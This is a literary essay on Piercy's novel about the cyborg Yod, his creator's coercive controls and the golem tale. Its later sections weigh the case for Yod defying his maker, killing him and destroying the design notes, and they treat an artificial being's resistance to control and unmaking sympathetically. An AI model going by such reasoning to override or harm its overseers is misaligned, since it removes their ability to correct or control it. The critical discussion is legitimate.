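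Avram has a case for some kind of control. Several earlier models were savagely violent, and anyone who lets a being as strong as Yod loose among children owes the neighbours a way to stop him. A device that prevented Yod from killing would meet that need, but Avram's controls can force him to kill when he does not want to.

### A will without the power to refuse

Yod plainly has a will by the time he speaks to the council. Autonomy also requires the ability to act on that will, which includes refusing an order. Yod has a good deal of freedom in daily life. He moves into the basement against Avram's wishes, walks out of the argument about the minyan and goes with Shira to fetch Ari. But he has no freedom to refuse once Avram orders him to fight or die.

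Yod's condition is more like a compulsion than imprisonment, because what stops him from leaving is in his own mind. But Avram designed this compulsion and sets it off at will, which nobody does with an ordinary one. Soldiers can sometimes refuse an order, and in his last message Yod says of that choice, "I had none."

Avram's orders do not explain all of Yod's violence, however. Yod kills Josh while on an errand for Shira. His design may make killing easy for him, but Josh's death contradicts the view that Yod is gentle and fights only because Avram forces him to.

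Yod lacks the power to strike, a description suggested by the title of Hicks's *Striking Cyborgs* (2002), a chapter on the novel. A human guard who worked Yod's hours for no pay could at least stop working. The psychologist Abraham Maslow thought that for the most fortunate workers, the job becomes so much a part of the self that taking it away would be almost like killing them. Avram made Yod's job part of him far more literally, but Yod begs the council to take the worst of it away.

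### Joseph of Prague

Malkah leaves Yod a tale in the Base about another made being who cannot resign. In the Prague ghetto around 1600, Rabbi Judah Loew fears an attack by a Christian mob and uses Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, to make a golem, a man of clay. Loew was a real scholar, and Malkah counts him among her ancestors. Piercy told the Jewish Women's Archive that she read nearly everybody's golem stories and also researched Loew "as he really was".

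The golem, Joseph, is enormous and immensely strong but knows almost nothing. Loew's granddaughter Chava, a highly educated woman, teaches him to read and write, much as Shira later teaches Yod to talk to people. Joseph listens as he goes about his duties, and what he hears puzzles him. Templeton's essay in Reactor lists some of his questions. He wonders why parents love their children, why men play cards when they lose more than they win, how anyone knows what work to do in the world, and why people make promises and break them.

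Joseph protects the ghetto successfully. He comes to think of himself as a man and pleads for the right to live as one. When the danger passes, Loew turns him back into clay.

Templeton calls this a cautionary tale about being "at the mercy of your creator". It is all the more alarming because Loew is no villain but a learned man who thought hard before he made Joseph. He made him to meet a danger, and once it is over and the ghetto can manage alone, he unmakes Joseph despite his loyalty. Yod could bleakly conclude that protecting Tikva well will only bring forward the day when it can do without him.

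Nguyen sees a warmer purpose in the tale. She thinks Malkah uses it to give Yod a share in Jewish history and in principles such as honour, hard work, community and self-defence. The tale can also be a warning, although self-defence is an awkward principle to teach someone whose maker can destroy him. Malkah, who is also one of Yod's makers, is unusually candid in telling him that her own ancestor destroyed a being who had asked to live.

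Templeton notes one large difference between the two creatures: Yod can change himself and Joseph cannot. Joseph can only plead with Loew, whereas Yod finds another way to act when his plea to the council fails.

### The last mission

Y-S summons the town to a meeting in the network and demands Yod, because it wants the technology. Avram agrees to hand him over, but orders Yod to blow himself up among the company's people. Avram is willing to lose Yod because he hopes to build another cyborg. He and Y-S are enemies, but both treat Yod as equipment and disagree only about who should use it.

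Yod goes, and destroys himself. He has arranged for Avram's laboratory to explode at the same moment, killing Avram and destroying his notes. Yod leaves a video message for the people he loved, which Botelho quotes from pages 415–416 of the Ballantine edition. He calls himself "a mistake". "A weapon should not have conscience," he says, and it should not be able to suffer for what it does or to feel regret and guilt.

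When Yod says that a weapon should not be conscious, he probably means that nobody should use a conscious being as a weapon, though the statement alone could be read as advice to build weapons with no conscience. Avram had already tried something close to that, and the results were either useless or savage. Yod also destroys the laboratory that might have produced more such weapons.

In a Jewish text that may date from the ninth century, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira create a man, who warns them that people will now abandon God and follow them instead. He tells them to reverse the letters they used to create him, and he turns to dust. Yod also condemns his own making, but out of concern for what it is like to be the creature rather than for God's standing.

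Botelho describes Yod's end as partly free, since he cannot override his programming but makes a "crucial autonomous decision" about the technology. Nguyen treats even his death as his choice. In her account, Yod blows himself up because he fears the pleasure he took in combat, and he destroys the laboratory so that neither Tikva nor any corporation can use the work done there to expand its military power. She also calls his death a sacrifice to free Ari.

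Nguyen is persuasive about the laboratory, but her account of the death is hard to reconcile with Yod's message, in which he says he had no choice. Avram ordered him to die. Yod may have been relieved that he would never enjoy killing again, and he surely wanted Ari to be safe, but a person can welcome an order without being free to refuse it. Blowing up the laboratory, however, was Yod's own idea. Avram meant to use up one weapon and then make the next, so Yod obeyed the order to die but refused the plan behind it by making sure Avram could not build another.

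### Was Yod right to kill Avram?

Nguyen quotes Haraway's remark that illegitimate offspring are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins", and that their fathers are "inessential". The remark suits Yod as a myth, but in the story Avram is an old man with a son, and he dies in his own laboratory.

Yod has serious reasons for what he does. Avram has destroyed earlier models for falling short, and he is now sending Yod to his death. He hopes to make a successor, who would probably be just as unable to refuse. The council could have intervened but has not freed Yod. Destroying the notes alone might not be enough, because Avram has built ten of these machines and presumably remembers much of how he did it.

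But Yod kills Avram to protect beings who do not yet exist. This is not self-defence, because the killing does not save Yod's own life. He could have used his message to ask Shira, Malkah and the town to stop Avram, although he had little reason to trust the town after the hearing.

Yod spares Malkah. If his only aim was to keep anyone from repeating the work, she was at least as great a risk as Avram, who failed nine times before her changes to the design succeeded. Yod loves Malkah and seems to trust her not to do it again. That is reasonable, but it means he was judging Avram as well as taking a precaution, and he may have wanted revenge. Yod had a strong case for destroying the laboratory, but less justification for killing Avram inside it.

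Yod had asked the council to release him from killing, and then he killed someone without being ordered to. This is some of the best evidence in the book that he can act on purposes of his own. It counts as evidence even if the killing was wrong, because people can misuse their autonomy and still have it.

### The surviving notes

Copies of the notes on Yod survive the explosion, so Shira is able to plan to build him again. In the end she respects his wishes and destroys the copies. Botelho is therefore wrong to write that the explosion guarantees that nobody will ever replicate Yod.

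A new cyborg built from the notes might have Yod's face and talents, but he would be someone else. He would not know Shira or remember tearing up a rosebush because he thought it was armed.

Yod wanted no successors, and Shira has good reason to listen to the only person who knew what such a life was like. Still, Yod could not refuse existence on behalf of someone else. A second Yod might have been glad to exist, as the first was during his short time with Shira and Ari. Nobody consents to being born, so if lack of consent alone made it wrong to create Yod, it would also be wrong to have children.

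Shira's plan differs from ordinary parenthood because she already has a role for the new being to fill. Parents may hope that their child will become a doctor or give them grandchildren, but they cannot design the child to want this. Even if Shira left out Yod's obedience and his pleasure in killing, she would still be making a man so that he would love her. If the new man later said he was happy, that would prove as little as Yod's delight in his affair with Malkah. Shira is in a better position than Malkah was, because she sees the problem before she has made anyone she could wrong.

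### Malkah's verdict and Nili

Malkah comes to agree with Yod and concludes that it was wrong to create "a conscious being as any kind of tool" (Ballantine edition, p. 412, quoted in Botelho). Her judgment applies to her own part in the work as well as Avram's.

Botelho argues that, in the novel, the purpose Yod was made for is to blame, not his creation. The plot supports her well, since Yod's existence brings happiness to him and others, and the disasters follow from his use as a weapon. On this view, someone could make an artificial person without doing wrong, provided that person was free to live for his or her own ends, but nobody in the book tries this.

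Malkah does not suggest trying it either. She would rather turn people into "partial machines" than give machines feelings and go on controlling them like robots, and she calls Nili "the right path". She is willing to take this path herself. At the end of the book, she and Nili leave Tikva for the hidden community in the Black Zone, where Malkah hopes to benefit from its technology. She is an experienced programmer in her seventies who knows roughly what she is asking for, so there is little doubt about her consent.

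Nili explains that her people clone themselves, engineer their genes and undergo further alterations after birth. "We have created ourselves to endure, to survive, to hold our land," she says in a passage Nguyen quotes. The "we" is her community. Nili did not choose her own genes, and the people who did were thinking partly about defence, as Avram was when he built Yod. She differs from Yod in that she can turn down a mission and nobody can order her to explode.

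Y-S's "apes" also pose a problem for Malkah's position, since they are humans altered to be stronger and faster. If making partial machines were right simply because they started out as people, what Y-S does would already be right. Malkah's objection to controlling feeling beings as if they were robots is more useful than her preference for altering humans, because it explains what is wrong with Avram's treatment of Yod and would apply equally to a human guard whose employer had surgically implanted the controls.

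Elissa Gurman raises a different objection in a 2011 *Science Fiction Studies* article, as Botelho reports. She finds the novel hesitant about Nili, saying that it hardly discusses how so much machinery might affect a human mind. It also stresses Nili's "traditional humanity and traditional femininity" more than her cyborg features, even giving her an uncomplicated motherhood. Gurman also argues, in a line Nguyen quotes, that the book values its technologically enhanced women "primarily for their mothering or reproductive abilities". If Gurman is right, Piercy makes the enhanced human acceptable by giving her reassuringly familiar traits.

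Nguyen disagrees and sees Nili and Riva, who are lovers, as a challenge to patriarchy and to the corporations, which keep knowledge about reproduction in the hands of a few. Nguyen is more convincing about femininity, because motherhood in a society of clones with no men is hardly traditional. But she does not answer Gurman's point about the mind. Readers learn a lot about Nili's muscles and reflexes but much less about whether anyone has altered what she wants, which was the most serious problem in Yod's case.

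### Piercy's questions about real machines

Piercy herself is more tentative than her character Malkah. In her 2017 interview with the Jewish Women's Archive, she said that the use of AI depends on who controls it, who pays for it and what they want it for. She suspected that it would have a growing place in "our endless wars", and she expected machines to approach consciousness "faster than we imagine". She then asked questions about murder, slavery and freeing such machines, but did not answer them.

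The questions about murder and slavery can have different answers. Destroying a machine that can suffer could be gravely wrong even if it has no plans for its life that an owner could frustrate. Yod can suffer and has such plans, so both questions arise in his case. Piercy said in People Who Make Books Happen's *Interview with Marge Piercy* (2020) that the ethical issues about AI "have only grown" since she wrote the novel.

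Opinion remained divided in 2026. In October, Anthropic banned cruel behaviour towards its Claude models without explicitly citing their welfare (*Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Pope Leo XIV told scientists that machines are "tools, not persons" and that giving them legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic Culture). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, objects that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them "extremely difficult to control" (quoted in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, TechSpot, 2026).
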